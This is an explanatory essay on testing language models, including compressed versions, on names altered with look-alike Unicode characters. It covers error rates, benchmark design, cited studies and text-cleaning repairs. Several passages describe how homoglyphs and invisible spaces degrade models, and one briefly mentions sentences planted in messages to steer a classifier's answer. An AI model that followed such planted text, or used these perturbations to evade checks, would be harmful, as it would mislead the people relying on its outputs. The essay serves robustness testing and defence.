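Every letter of "Сара" has a Latin look-alike, so its skeleton is "Capa", a different name. Software that replaced the Cyrillic letters with these look-alikes would turn Sara into Capa. The correct Latin version requires transliteration, which matches letters by sound rather than shape.

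The three examples also correspond to the classes that the Unicode Consortium distinguishes. "Anna" and "Annа" are mixed-script confusables, because the second name mixes two alphabets. "Capa" and "Сара" are whole-script confusables, because each is written entirely in its own alphabet. "Corner" and "Comer" are single-script confusables, because both are written in the same alphabet. A filter that looks for two alphabets within a name catches "Annа" but misses the other two, so it would get a perfect score on a test that contained only names like "Annа".

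The right response depends on the task and on what else the system knows. OpenSanctions contrasts combining records, where a birth date or an identity number can settle the matter, with sanctions screening, where there may be only a name and perhaps a country. Screening rules require staff to investigate even partial or ambiguous matches. For the clinic and two other uses, the answer key might look like this:

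| Task | Retyped name | Two people, similar names | Genuine name in another script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a patient's record, birth date known | Match if the dates agree | Keep apart | Match to the same spelling or a confirmed transliteration |
| Screening against a sanctions list, name only | Flag for a person to check | Flag for a person to check | Flag if a transliteration is on the list |
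| Copying a name into a legal document | Copy exactly and mention the odd letter | Copy exactly | Copy exactly, without comment |

Whether a look-alike character is suspicious also depends on the surrounding text. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "circle", which is a reasonable web address before ".com", and its Cyrillic look-alike, which is reasonable before the Russian ending ".рф". A browser might warn the user if the Cyrillic version appeared before ".com". Similarly, one Cyrillic letter in an otherwise English record is worth mentioning, but "Сара" is unremarkable in a message written in Russian.

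Names alone can't prove that two records belong to the same person, even if they match in every byte. A test item with a retyped name therefore needs other evidence, such as a birth date or an address. Without it, the answer key can fairly accept only flagging the pair or asking for more information.

### False merges and false splits

A false merge treats two people as one, and a false split treats one person as two. In a clinic, a false merge can put someone else's allergies in Anna's record, and a false split can hide Anna's own. Each has its own rate:

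false merge rate = pairs of different people judged the same / all pairs of different people

false split rate = pairs of the same person judged different / all pairs of the same person

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, measured both kinds of error on names from the Mongol Empire and its neighbours. The names belong to 84 historical people and survive in several languages, scripts and systems of transcription. Each question asks whether two mentions refer to the same person, and a model can answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". The researchers deliberately included different people with similar or identical names, such as two people recorded as Oghul Qaimish.

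The test had five questions about different people with identical names. Five models saw only the names, and all 25 of their answers were wrong. The researchers then added a short description of each person from historical sources, with details such as dates, relatives and offices. With the descriptions, 24 answers were right and one was "ambiguous". The scoring counts "ambiguous" as wrong, although it is the sensible answer when two names are identical and there is no other information. Some of the 25 wrong answers may therefore have been "ambiguous" rather than false merges.

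The same scoring makes accuracy hard to interpret on the larger set of 316 questions with names only:

| Model | Right, of all questions | Answered "ambiguous" | Right, when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.1% | 95.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.1% | 63.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.1% | 0% | 67.1% |

Sol never wrongly merged two people or split one, whereas Qwen3 guessed on every question and was wrong on a third of them. Yet by accuracy alone, Qwen3 is the best of the three and Sol looks almost useless, so a tester should also report the share of "ambiguous" answers next to the rates of wrong merges and wrong splits.

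Qwen3, with 8 billion weights, was the only model that Chen and Zhang ran in a quantized version. Given both names and descriptions, it answered 88% of 108 questions correctly. It falsely merged 13 of the 54 pairs of different people (24%) and falsely split none of the 54 pairs of the same person. Given only the descriptions, it kept ten of those 13 pairs apart, so the names evidently led it to the wrong answer in those ten cases. The overall difference between the two conditions could still be due to chance.

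These results can't show what compression did, because Chen and Zhang didn't run the full Qwen3. The names also resemble each other in spelling, and none contains a look-alike character swapped in for the test. The design still carries over to a test of compressed models, provided both versions of the model answer the same questions. Suppose a tester does this with 100 pairs of each kind:

| Measure, out of 100 | Full model | Compressed model |
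|---|---|---|
| False merges, different people | 6 | 14 |
| False splits, retyped names | 6 | 2 |
| Exact copies | 97 | 91 |
| Unprompted flags, retyped names | 40 | 22 |
| Unprompted flags, genuine Cyrillic names | 3 | 3 |

Between the first two rows, accuracy falls only from 94% to 92%, but false merges more than double. If compression caused nine new false merges and fixed one old one, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.02, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

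False merges also add up when a system compares one name with many. At a false merge rate of 0.1%, a clinic that checks each new patient against 20,000 records would get 20 wrong matches for each one. The rate from a test full of similar names will be higher than the rate for randomly chosen patients, so the tester needs a second test on random pairs to get a rate that can be multiplied by the number of records.

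### Exact copying and unprompted flags

Exact copying means the model returns the same code points it received. The tester asks it to repeat a name or put it in a form, then compares the name it returns with the original. If a model receives "Annа" with a Cyrillic last letter and returns "Anna", the copy looks correct but is wrong because the last code point has changed.

Text recognition is often measured by character error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and replaced characters divided by the length of the correct string. The copy of "Annа" has one replacement in four characters, so its rate is 25%. Moe and Roald caution that rates from different programs are hard to compare because the programs prepare text differently before counting. For names, a tester can apply NFC to both strings and then compare code points. This accepts an ë stored in either of its two forms but still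 catches the swapped а. NFKC would be a poor choice because it would also accept "Rosa" as a copy of "Roſa".

A system that receives its text as an image can pass this test only by luck, since the Latin and Cyrillic letters produce the same picture. The tester should leave those items out of the score for exact copying and report the limitation separately.

Unprompted flagging is the share of altered names for which the model mentions the odd letter during another task, such as drafting an appointment letter. The request must not hint that a name may contain a strange character, because a hint can affect how the results should be interpreted. Chen and Zhang asked five models about ten identities that historians have not settled, and all 50 answers were "ambiguous". But their instructions described the cases as unresolved, so the result shows only that the models could use that answer when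 told it was acceptable.

The tester should count how often the model makes the same kind of remark about unaltered names and genuine names in other scripts. A model that comments on every Cyrillic letter would get a perfect score on the altered names, but it would also treat genuine names such as Сара as suspicious.

### Checking that people confuse the names

A retyped name belongs in the test only if readers take it for the original. In *ShamFinder*, Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019) did a similar check on single characters to help detect forged web addresses. They drew 52,457 characters in one typeface as black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels and counted the pixels that differed between each pair. People recruited online rated a sample of pairs from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing"). The average rating was 3.57 for pairs that differed by four pixels and 2.57 for pairs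 that differed by five, so the researchers counted two characters as look-alikes if they differed by at most four.

To remove careless raters, the researchers mixed in pairs of unrelated characters and discarded all answers from anyone who called such a pair confusing. They also discarded all answers from anyone who called two identical pictures distinct. This second rule guarantees that identical pictures score well, so those scores are not evidence of anything. The rule has less influence on the comparison between four and five dots.

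In a second experiment, the researchers compared their list with the Unicode Consortium's. Raters found the typical pair on both lists "confusing", but they gave the Consortium's pairs a lower average rating. They most often called three of the Consortium's pairs "very distinct". One of these contained a supposed look-alike for u, and the other two contained supposed look-alikes for y. These results are another reason not to rely on skeletons alone.

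Their own list has a different drawback for names. Most of its look-alikes for o are accented forms of the same letter. Accents are part of how a person's name is spelled, so "José" and "Jose" belong in a test of spelling variants rather than look-alike characters.

For names, the tester can adapt the experiment as follows:

1. Show readers whole names, in the typeface and size that the real system uses.
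2. Ask whether the two are the same name, without mentioning alphabets.
3. Mix in pairs that are identical and pairs that are plainly different, and decide beforehand how many mistakes on these disqualify a reader.
4. Keep a retyped name only if nearly all the remaining readers accept it as the original.
5. For two people with similar names, record the share of readers who confused them, so that the results can separate hard pairs from easy ones.

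Clerks often compare a name on the screen with one they remember, which is harder than comparing two names side by side. They may therefore confuse names more often than the experiment suggests.

Latin a and Cyrillic а need little checking because IANA, which manages the internet's registries of names and numbers, lists them as identical. The Unicode Consortium also has a shorter file of characters that a designer would probably draw the same way in a matching typeface. A tester with few volunteers can start with that file.

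### Choosing the names fairly

Some names are easier to alter than others, which can bias the choice of names. "Rosa" has three letters with Cyrillic look-alikes (о, ѕ and а), while "Finn" has only one (і). If the tester picks the names that are easiest to alter, names like "Rosa" will be more common in the test than among the clinic's patients. It's better to draw the names first, in proportions that match the people the system serves, then change the same number of letters in each. Results for short and long names should stay separate, because one changed letter is a quarter of "Anna" but a tenth of "Montgomery".

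The test also needs the clean form of each altered name, so that the tester can calculate the extra loss under compression. Names from languages that use Cyrillic should be in a separate group, since people with these names are more likely to have a keyboard set to the wrong alphabet. Combining real first names and surnames into invented full names avoids exposing patients.

A model may recognise a well-known person from a damaged name, which can distort the result. Chen and Zhang sorted their 84 people into 14 prominent, 41 less prominent and 29 obscure ones before testing. With names alone, one of the five models clearly matched prominent people more easily, while evidence of this effect in the other four was weak or absent. A tester can check for it by including some famous names and reporting their results separately, but ordinary names should make up most of a clinic's test.

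Several other rules from that benchmark are worth copying. No person appears in both the development questions and the final ones, and different people with identical names stay in the same set. A limit on questions per pair of people prevents someone with many recorded spellings from dominating the score. Half of the questions compare names of the same person, and half compare names of different people. Chen and Zhang also stopped changing the questions before running any model on the final set.

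Their first test set attached the same description to every mention of a person, so a model could match two names from the accompanying text alone. They rebuilt the set with evidence from a separate source for each mention. A clinic testing patient records could easily repeat the original mistake. The two records for Anna should contain separately written details, such as a birth date in one and the same date in a referral letter in the other. If one record is a copy of the other with a single letter changed, the model can match them without reading the name.

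## How models read look-alike characters

A language model receives the Cyrillic а in "Annа" as a different token from the Latin letter, even though the two look alike. Whether it still interprets the text correctly depends on what it learned about that character in training and on how much the surrounding words make clear. Two detailed tests, one on a small model and one on large commercial models, had opposite results. Both altered ordinary text, and neither tested whether models can tell names apart.

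### A small model on altered messages

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested Laya, the small model from the compression experiments described earlier, which sorts a text into one of several named options. A version trained further on invented cases correctly sorted 87.1% of 566 invented messages. Khan and P then altered the characters in every message and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

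| Change to the message | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| Greek look-alikes for 30% of letters | 11.8% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters | 19.7% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Invisible spaces after 30% of characters | 36.5% |
| Invisible spaces after every character | 72% |

Laya lost 57% of its right answers on the fully altered text, leaving it right on about 37% of the messages. Random guessing would get about 23%, so the text had become close to unreadable for Laya, although a person would hardly see a difference.

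Invisible characters did more damage than look-alikes at the same rate, the opposite of what Khan and P had expected. An invisible space leaves every letter unchanged but alters how the tokenizer splits the text. Across 16 kinds of change, the loss rose with the growth in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the changes by token growth and by loss gave the same order.

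Some of the loss may have come from length alone. Laya reads at most 512 tokens, and the message comes after the question and options, so the end of a long altered message could be cut off. The messages are also synthetic, as in the compression experiments.

One wrong letter in a patient's name is far less than 10% of a typical message, so by these figures it would barely affect Laya's accuracy. But Laya only had to classify each message, and it can sort a complaint about a bill correctly without knowing who sent it.

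### Large models on contracts and medical instructions

In February 2026, paultendo's *The new DDoS* tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three invented documents: a software licence, a consulting contract and discharge instructions for a heart patient. The discharge instructions contained "not" 28 times, and misreading any one of these could reverse a piece of medical advice.

| Document | Lowercase letters replaced | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
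|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting contract | 57% | Every clause right in 3 of 3 runs | Every clause right in 3 of 3 runs |
| Discharge instructions | 54% | All 28 uses of "not" right in 3 of 3 runs | All 28 uses of "not" right in 3 of 3 runs |

GPT-5.2 used 4,567 tokens to read the altered contract and 881 to read the clean one, and the increase for Sonnet was similar. A clinic that pays by the token would pay about five times as much to process such a document but get the same answers.

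In five reviews of a contract with a few altered words, Sonnet mentioned the strange characters four times and GPT-5.2 never did. When paultendo asked directly whether the document contained unusual characters, GPT-5.2 identified all the kinds of replacement. It could evidently detect them but didn't mention them in a contract review unprompted, so it would score zero on this test by the measure of unprompted flagging described earlier.

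These results are limited because they come from only three documents, and repeated runs on one document are weak evidence of how a model would do on another. Some scores also changed in ways the alterations can't explain. On the licence, Sonnet named an average of 26.2 of 30 risky terms in the clean text, 22.0 with three letters replaced and 28.0 with twelve replaced. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, covered only 10 of 23 points even in the clean licence, so its results can't show much about look-alikes.

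The author also offers a detection tool, namespace-guard, and recommends it in the same post. The finding that a model doesn't mention altered letters supports the case for such a tool. The author's interest gives less reason to doubt the finding that models read the altered text correctly, because that finding doesn't help the case for the tool.

### Why these tests don't settle the case of names

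The consulting contract says that the consultant's liability "shall not be limited to the total fees paid". When "not" is damaged, hardly any other word fits between "shall" and "be limited", and both models read it correctly every time. The rest of a sentence seldom narrows down a name that much.

A model that treats an unfamiliar character as a gap will tend to fill it with the most common possibility. Suppose a clinic has 60 patients called Anna and 35 called Anne, and the last letter of each name is unreadable. Guessing "Anna" every time is right for all 60 and wrong for all 35. The errors would fall on people with less common names, and a test on famous or common names would miss these errors.

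The Cyrillic а is a common letter in Russian, and most large models have probably been trained on enough Russian text to learn its sound. Rarer look-alikes are more likely to cause errors. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots recognised many look-alikes but failed to recognise a form of the digit 7 that people read easily.

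The best evidence on text without helpful context comes from scanned Uzbek reports, where the alphabets get mixed by accident. Ochilov and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with about 7 billion weights, to correct the output of text recognition software. It repaired 52.4% of the 359 wrong-alphabet errors but also changed 1,132 correct characters, many of them in codes such as "KMK 2.01.03-19" that it mistook for misspelled words. A model the researchers had trained for this task, which reads bytes instead of tokens, repaired 91.3% of the errors and damaged only 84 correct characters.

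An unusual surname is like such a code in that nothing in the sentence confirms its spelling. This failure differs from Laya's because a model that is good at repairing words may be more likely to wrongly change the name.

### Does the extra length cause the loss?

The correlation in Laya's results suggests that look-alike characters do harm by lengthening the token sequence, as misspellings do. But the correlation can't show that length is the cause, because replacing more letters also leaves fewer familiar letters. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet read contracts five times their normal length without misreading a clause, so extra tokens don't have to cause errors in a capable model.

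*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, October 2026) is a more direct check that uses names. The researchers collected 601 pairs of names that belong to the same person, such as a stage name and a birth name. Each name had an established spelling in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. They also paired each person with someone similar, such as Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon. The model had to answer whether two names referred to the same person.

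Qwen2.5-7B recognised far fewer matching pairs when both names were in Devanagari:

| Language of the question | Matches recognised, Devanagari names | Matches recognised, Latin names |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 8.5% | 35.1% |
| Hindi | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| English | 28.2% | 56.3% |

It correctly kept different people apart at least 99.6% of the time in all six cases. Almost all its errors were therefore false splits.

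The tokenizer cut the Devanagari names into 16.5 tokens on average, roughly three times as finely as the Latin ones. Gopal and colleagues converted them into Latin letters with five automatic methods, which reduced the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens but did not reliably restore the score. Using each name's established Latin spelling did restore it, but the automatic methods matched that spelling exactly for fewer than 5% of names. The scores of Gemma and Llama models, whose tokenizers cut Devanagari less finely than Qwen's, also depended on the script.

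This counts against the idea that shorter sequences are enough. A familiar spelling seems to matter more, and a name with a look-alike character is an unfamiliar string, however few tokens it takes. Length may still have some effect, because the converted names were longer than the established Latin ones. The task also requires knowledge that a clinic's system wouldn't need, such as which stage name belongs to which person. But among the 154 pairs whose Latin spellings were more than 80% alike, Qwen recognised only 10.8% in Devanagari and 32.1% in Latin when the questions were in Marathi.

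Much of the failure came from the model setting its threshold for "yes" too high. In a further test with names in Malayalam, a script from southern India, Qwen answered "no" to nearly all pairs and accepted only 5.3% of the matching ones. Yet it could tell the pairs apart, since a randomly drawn matching pair got a higher score for "yes" than a randomly drawn non-matching pair 92.5% of the time.

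Gopal and colleagues then chose a constant using a separate set of names and added it to Qwen's scores for the Devanagari names. On 120 held-out names with questions in Marathi, the share of matches Qwen accepted rose from 5.8% to 80.8%, and the share of different people it wrongly merged rose from 0.8% to 5.0%. A 5% false merge rate might be acceptable when a clerk is already comparing two names, but it would be far too high for a search through all of a clinic's records.

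Other models tended to accept pairs instead. The 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 accepted 91.8% of matching Devanagari pairs, but also about 75% of the pairs of different people. On a test with only matching pairs, it would have scored far above Qwen.

### Text packed into vectors

In all these tests, the model received the full text. A system that shortens its input can drop the look-alike character before the text reaches the model.

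*CompLLM* (Berton, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cuts long documents into segments of up to 20 tokens, and a small addition to the model turns each segment into half as many vectors as it has tokens. The model's own weights stay the same, and it receives the question as ordinary tokens. On short documents the answers were about as good as those from the full text, and on documents of more than 50,000 tokens they were better on average.

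The vectors are meant to keep the meaning of a text but not its spelling. Berton and colleagues expect "with" and "wiht" to get similar vectors, so they don't consider the method suitable for finding typing errors or counting letters. They base this expectation on the method's design, not on measurements.

For names, the effect would depend on the task. If "Annа" and "Anna" get almost the same vector, the system is more likely to find Anna's record, but it can't copy the odd character exactly or warn anyone about it. Similar vectors for "Corner" and "Comer" would be dangerous because the system could merge two patients' records. Meaning does little to distinguish these names, since a surname identifies its owner almost entirely by its spelling.

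A second difficulty is that the model gets the name in the question as tokens and the name in the record as vectors. If a clerk asks about Anna Corner, the model has to match the two. The addition was trained to produce vectors on stories and exam passages, in which names presumably had ordinary spellings. Berton and colleagues point out that such methods can't handle kinds of text missing from their training, and that a version trained only on English couldn't compress Chinese or program code. An English record with a stray Cyrillic letter may be a milder case of the same problem.

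The compression can be switched off without changing the model, so a tester can run the same name items with and without it. Any difference then comes from the vectors alone.

### Text turned into images

Drawing text as an image hides which alphabet a letter came from, which helps with some tasks. *Pixel-KWS* (2026) describes a system that listens for a keyword the user has typed. The researchers replaced letters with look-alikes wherever they could, changing 67% of characters. This raised the error rate of a version that read the keyword as characters by about 31 points on one test set and 25 on another. A system that reads the keyword as a picture should be affected much less, because the picture barely changes.

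A model can't always correct a misread character. In *FocusVTC*, Zhong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3.5-9B copy text from small, low-resolution images. In 5-point type, it got 1.79% of the characters wrong in news and reports and 64.70% wrong in random strings of letters and digits. The images were equally hard to see, but in the news text the model could work out most of the blurred letters from the surrounding words.

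At the 9-point size the researchers chose for their system, the character error rate on random strings was 3.9%. If errors were independent, the model would read a ten-letter name correctly about 67% of the time, and an identifier of 32 random digits and letters only 28% of the time. Names are more predictable than random strings, so the real figure for names is probably higher, though unusual names would benefit least.

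FocusVTC reduces the problem by zooming. The model first reads the whole document at 72 dots per inch, then views selected regions at 144. On a test of searching long texts, this used about a third as many tokens as the plain text and scored 87.4, compared with 36.6 for the same model without zooming. But it succeeded only 72% of the time when it had to copy a long random identifier, compared with 98% and 100% on two other single-item searches. Zhong and colleagues point out that one misread digit can make the whole answer wrong.

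The typeface matters too. The score on the identifier task fell from 72% to 63% when Verdana replaced DejaVu Sans. In passages full of easily confused sequences such as "rn", "cl" and "vv", DejaVu Sans caused fewer errors on "rn" and "cl". The typeface could therefore affect whether the system can tell the patients Corner and Comer apart.

If a typeface draws the Latin a and the Cyrillic а identically, zooming in can't reveal which code point was used. In such a typeface, the Russian name "Сара" looks the same as the Latin word "Capa". *All-in-One Multilingual Scene Text Recognition with Script-aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that its system for reading text in photographs still sometimes returned Latin letters for Cyrillic ones that looked the same. In a letter written in Russian, the surrounding text shows which is meant, but a form with only the name may give no clue.

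### Do compressed models do worse on such names?

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to compare a model with its own compressed version on names containing look-alike characters. Two studies each did only part of this. Khan and Tiwari compressed Laya, and Khan and P altered the characters it reads.

The closest result for a text-generating model comes from Ayadi and colleagues, who found that Llama-3 with 8 billion weights handled altered trivia questions about as well at 4 bits as at full precision. Their 15 changes included leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, such as 6 for b, but no Unicode look-alikes. Leetspeak is visible to the reader, and models' training data contains plenty of it from the web. Trivia questions also usually have enough context to identify the person in question.

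Heavily compressed models may mistake rare surnames for misspellings, as one did with a rare word. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small compressed models on rare words. At full precision, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. In a 2-bit format, it could still use the word in a sentence, but when asked for a definition, it answered that "dirge" was not an official English word and might be a misspelling of "dire".

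Compressed speech recognition models can make similar errors. In *TARQ* (2026), some compressed versions of Whisper-base transcribed "Valjean" as "vagion" or "vageau". The paper presents these examples to show that its own compression method gets the name right, so they don't indicate how often such errors happen.

An experiment to fill the gap would need to separate three possible causes: the unfamiliar character, the longer token sequence and the lack of context. It can do this by testing four forms of the same sentence.

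| Form | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Anna Corner is at the clinic. | The starting score |
| Look-alike in an ordinary word | Anna Corner is at the cliniс. | Reading with help from context |
| Look-alike in the name | Annа Corner is at the clinic. | Reading without that help |
| Clean name, fed to the model one letter at a time | A, n, n, a | Longer token sequence alone |

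In the last form, the tester bypasses the tokenizer and gives the model the name as single-letter tokens. If this split spelling causes as much loss as the look-alike does, the longer sequence is enough to explain the failure. If it causes little loss, the problem is the strange character.

The test would then run as follows:

1. Take about 1,000 names and build the three kinds of pair described earlier.
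2. For each pair, give the model two short records and ask whether they belong to the same person. Allow "same", "different" and "cannot tell" as answers. Include a birth date or other evidence in half of the items and leave it out of the rest.
3. Test exact copying separately.
4. Run the full model and versions at 8, 4 and 3 bits, plus a pruned version if the developer is considering one. Repeat this with a model of about 1 billion weights and one of about 8 billion, because small models have lost more in other tests.
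5. Run each version again with the questions grouped differently. In Gopal and colleagues' tests, the grouping alone changed the answers to 126 of 28,848 questions about matching pairs, or 0.4%.

The tester should save the model's scores for each answer as well as the answers. Compression could move all the scores slightly towards "different" without making the model any worse at telling people apart. Many false splits would then appear at once, much as Qwen rejected nearly all the matching names in Malayalam. From the answers alone, the tester would conclude that compression had destroyed the model's knowledge of names. With the scores, the tester could check whether matching pairs still rank above the others.

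Laya would be an easy place to start. It is open, its answers didn't change between repeated runs, and it can be given "same", "different" and "cannot tell" as its three options. It can't copy text, so the copying task would need a text-generating model. Its results also might not carry over to larger models, because Laya and GPT-5.2 coped differently with heavily altered text.

Systems that shorten the text need separate tests with the weights held fixed. Running one test each with the full text, packed vectors and images separates the effects of compressing the text from those of compressing the weights.

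## Repairing the failures and testing again

A developer can repair a system at four points: the text before the model reads it, the training, the way the model takes in characters, and the compression. Cleaning the text takes the least work because the weights stay the same. Any repair that changes the weights produces a new full model, so the developer has to redo the comparison with the compressed version.

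### Cleaning the text first

A text cleaner replaces look-alike characters and deletes invisible ones before the model receives the message. It takes almost no time to run, but its author has to decide which words it may change. A narrow cleaner changes only words that mix alphabets, while a broad one changes every letter that has a Latin look-alike.

| Name as typed | Narrow cleaner | Broad cleaner |
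|---|---|---|
| Annа, with one Cyrillic letter | Anna | Anna |
| Сара, the Russian spelling of Sara | Сара | Capa |
| Анна, the Russian spelling of Anna | Анна | Aннa, now in two alphabets |
| Cара, the Russian Sara with a Latin C | Сара | Capa |

Besides renaming Sara, the broad cleaner damages the Russian name "Анна". It replaces а with its Latin look-alike but leaves н, which has none, so a correctly typed name ends up with letters from two alphabets.

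The narrow cleaner has to choose which alphabet to convert each word to. "Cара" has one Latin letter and three Cyrillic ones, so the sensible repair is to make the Latin letter Cyrillic. A rule that always converts to Latin would produce "Capa" again. A name with two letters from each alphabet needs a person to decide. The narrow cleaner also can't repair a Latin name typed entirely in Cyrillic letters. If someone called Capa appears as "Сара", the string has the same code points as the Russian name Sara.

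The system should store the string it received and give the model a cleaned copy, because the cleaning can't be reversed. Once "Annа" and "Anna" have both become "Anna", nothing shows which one the record contained. The system needs the original to copy a name exactly into a legal document, to find older records with the same look-alike letter, and to clean the text again when the Unicode data is updated. A model that reads only the cleaned copy can't detect the look-alike letter, so the program should compare the two copies and warn the user.

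Khan and P tried both kinds of cleaner on Laya. The narrow one removed invisible spaces and replaced Cyrillic look-alikes only inside Latin words. They finalized its code before testing it on twelve other Unicode edits, including soft hyphens, full-width letters and Greek look-alikes. Under those edits, Laya lost 34.9% of its right answers without a cleaner and 23.7% with the narrow one.

The broad cleaner applied NFKC, deleted all invisible formatting characters and replaced Greek as well as Cyrillic look-alikes. It cut the loss to 1.5%, but this only shows how well such rules can work when their authors know every edit in advance, as they did here.

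Neither cleaner changed Laya's accuracy on the 566 unaltered messages, of which 120 were in languages other than English. This doesn't show that names survive, because Laya would sort a complaint from Sara correctly even if the cleaner had renamed her Capa. Deleting formatting characters can also damage ordinary spelling, since many Persian words contain an invisible one, the zero-width non-joiner. The broad cleaner also deletes separate accents after Latin letters, which would remove the tone mark from the Yoruba letter ọ́, because Unicode has no single code point for it.

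After adding a cleaner, the tester runs the name items again with it on and off. Retyped names should now match, genuine Cyrillic names should come through unchanged, and Corner and Comer should remain distinct. Those two names have the same skeleton, so skeletons can't be used as the cleaned text. Some altered items should come from a person who hasn't seen the cleaner's rules. Khan and P's narrow cleaner also deleted sentences planted in a message to steer Laya's answer. It reduced the success of the wordings it was built from by 72%, but that of new wordings by only 27%.

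Some edits will get past any cleaner, and a low probability for the model's best answer gives some warning of them. Khan and P measured how well this signal separated messages that Unicode edits or irrelevant padding had pushed to a wrong answer from the same messages unaltered. It scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar, unaltered messages wrongly flagged 15% of messages with new option names or in other languages. A threshold set on standard English could likewise send dialect writers to a person more often than other writers, so the tester should measure false alarms separately for each form.

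### Training on altered text

Khan and P also tried to make Laya more resistant to altered text. They trained it on its 2,818 original cases plus 761 altered copies, and trained a control model on the same cases plus 761 unaltered copies. One version learned from copies with character noise (typing errors, capitals, Cyrillic look-alikes and invisible spaces). When tested on the same kinds of noise, it lost only 5.8 points less than the control, and on other Unicode edits it lost only 3.7 points less.

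Another version was trained on a mixture of character noise, irrelevant padding and planted sentences. Its loss from new character edits and padding together was 20%, compared with 25% for the control. On the Unicode edits alone, the training reduced a loss of about 35% by 3 points. It also cut the success rate of newly worded planted sentences from 33% to 3%, so the method works for some alterations but barely works for character edits.

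The broad cleaner did far more against Unicode edits without any training. But cleaning doesn't correct spelling, and the two repairs worked best together. Averaged over all the character edits and padding, the undefended model lost 23.0% of its right answers, compared with 17.1% with the broad cleaner, 16.0% with the mixed training and 9.1% with both. Khan and P ran each training recipe only once, and two runs of an earlier recipe had differed by about 1 point on average, so small differences between recipes mean little.

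For dialect, Ziems and colleagues used their Multi-VALUE rules to rewrite training questions as well as test questions. These are the scores of RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on rule-made versions of the CoQA questions:

| Training questions | Standard | Indian English | Urban African American English | Singapore English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 81.8% | 76.1% | 76.6% | 68.8% |
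| All the dialect rules mixed | 80.6% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Singapore English rules only | 81.5% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 80.2% |

Mixing all the rules lowered the score on standard English by 1.2 points. Training on Singapore English alone lowered it by only 0.3 and helped with the other two dialects almost as much as mixing did, perhaps because Singapore English differs so much from standard English that it exposes the model to many different constructions.

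When the same rules generate both the training and the test questions, a model might simply learn the software's quirks. Testing on questions that dialect speakers have corrected partly guards against this. On corrected Indian English, mixed training raised RoBERTa's score from 77.7% to 79.7%, and training on Indian English rules raised it to 80.5%. On corrected Chicano English, which is close to the standard form, mixed training lowered the score from 81.6% to 80.5%. Training meant to help speakers of other dialects can therefore slightly lower a model's score on a dialect it already handles well.

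The rules change grammar but mostly leave spelling alone. In August 2026, Srivastava and Chiang studied the opposite kind of alteration through continued pre-training, which trains a finished model on more raw text. They used Llama-2 with 7 billion weights and web pages in German, Italian and Arabic, nearly all in the standard language. They compared random character changes, different splits into tokens, random replacement tokens and spelling changes based on pronunciation. They also trained a version of the model on unaltered pages.

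They then froze each model, trained a simple classifier on its internal representations of standard text, and tested it on dialect. Random character changes gave the best result in six of the nine combinations of language and task. Comparing them with the unaltered pages shows how much the noise itself contributed. These are the average gains on dialect over the original model, across three tasks per language:

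| Language | Unaltered pages | Pages with character noise |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Italian | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Arabic | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |

About two thirds of the overall gain came from training on more text in the language. The noise brought a large further gain only for German, whose dialects in these tests differ from the standard mainly in spelling. Scores on standard text rose by 0.8 points on average across all the kinds of training. A smaller repeat with Qwen2-7B gave similar results, except that the original model remained best at recognising names in German and Arabic text.

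The gain from character noise had almost no correlation with improvement in bits per character (0.01), but it correlated strongly with how similarly the model represented the standard and dialect versions of a sentence (0.81). A tester who judged this repair by perplexity or bits per character would therefore miss the gain.

If the German result carries over to English, training on character noise should help with spellings such as "tryna" but do little for a missing "is". The grammatical rules cover the missing "is", so a developer could train on both kinds of altered text. After any such training, the tester has to compress the new model and calculate all four scores again, because an improvement in the full model may be lost in rounding, and none of these experiments compared a repaired model with a compressed copy of it. Any temperature fitted to the old model's probabilities also has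 to be refitted.

### Understanding a dialect and writing it

*DiaLLM* tested whether training models on dialect also makes them write in dialect. The researchers took three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights and continued their training on about 20 million tokens of real speech and writing from 18 varieties of English. Next, they trained the models on answers to instructions, using either ordinary answers or answers converted by the Multi-VALUE rules into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Finally, they rewarded answers with more dialect features.

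The first two stages largely determined how well the models did on tests of understanding, and the final one mainly changed how they wrote. For each variety, two people compared answers from a model trained on dialect answers with answers from an ordinary instruction-trained model. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained model's answer more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English, which is no better than chance. The six judges were not dialect specialists and often disagreed.

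An automatic classifier found the most dialect features in the answers from one training method, but an AI judge rated that method's answers the least dialectal in all three varieties. One answer in the Indian English style began "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating", which uses a real feature of the dialect where many speakers would not. An automatic count of features is therefore a poor test of dialect writing, and a developer needs speakers of the dialect to judge the answers.

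Real dialect text did not reliably improve understanding either. Qwen's score on language tasks rewritten in African American English rose from 56.1% to 65.6% after the first two stages with ordinary answers, but Gemma's fell from 52.8% to 43.7%. General ability also declined, with Qwen's score on hard reasoning tasks falling from 70.0% to 53.7%, although one version of the final stage raised it to 74.2%.

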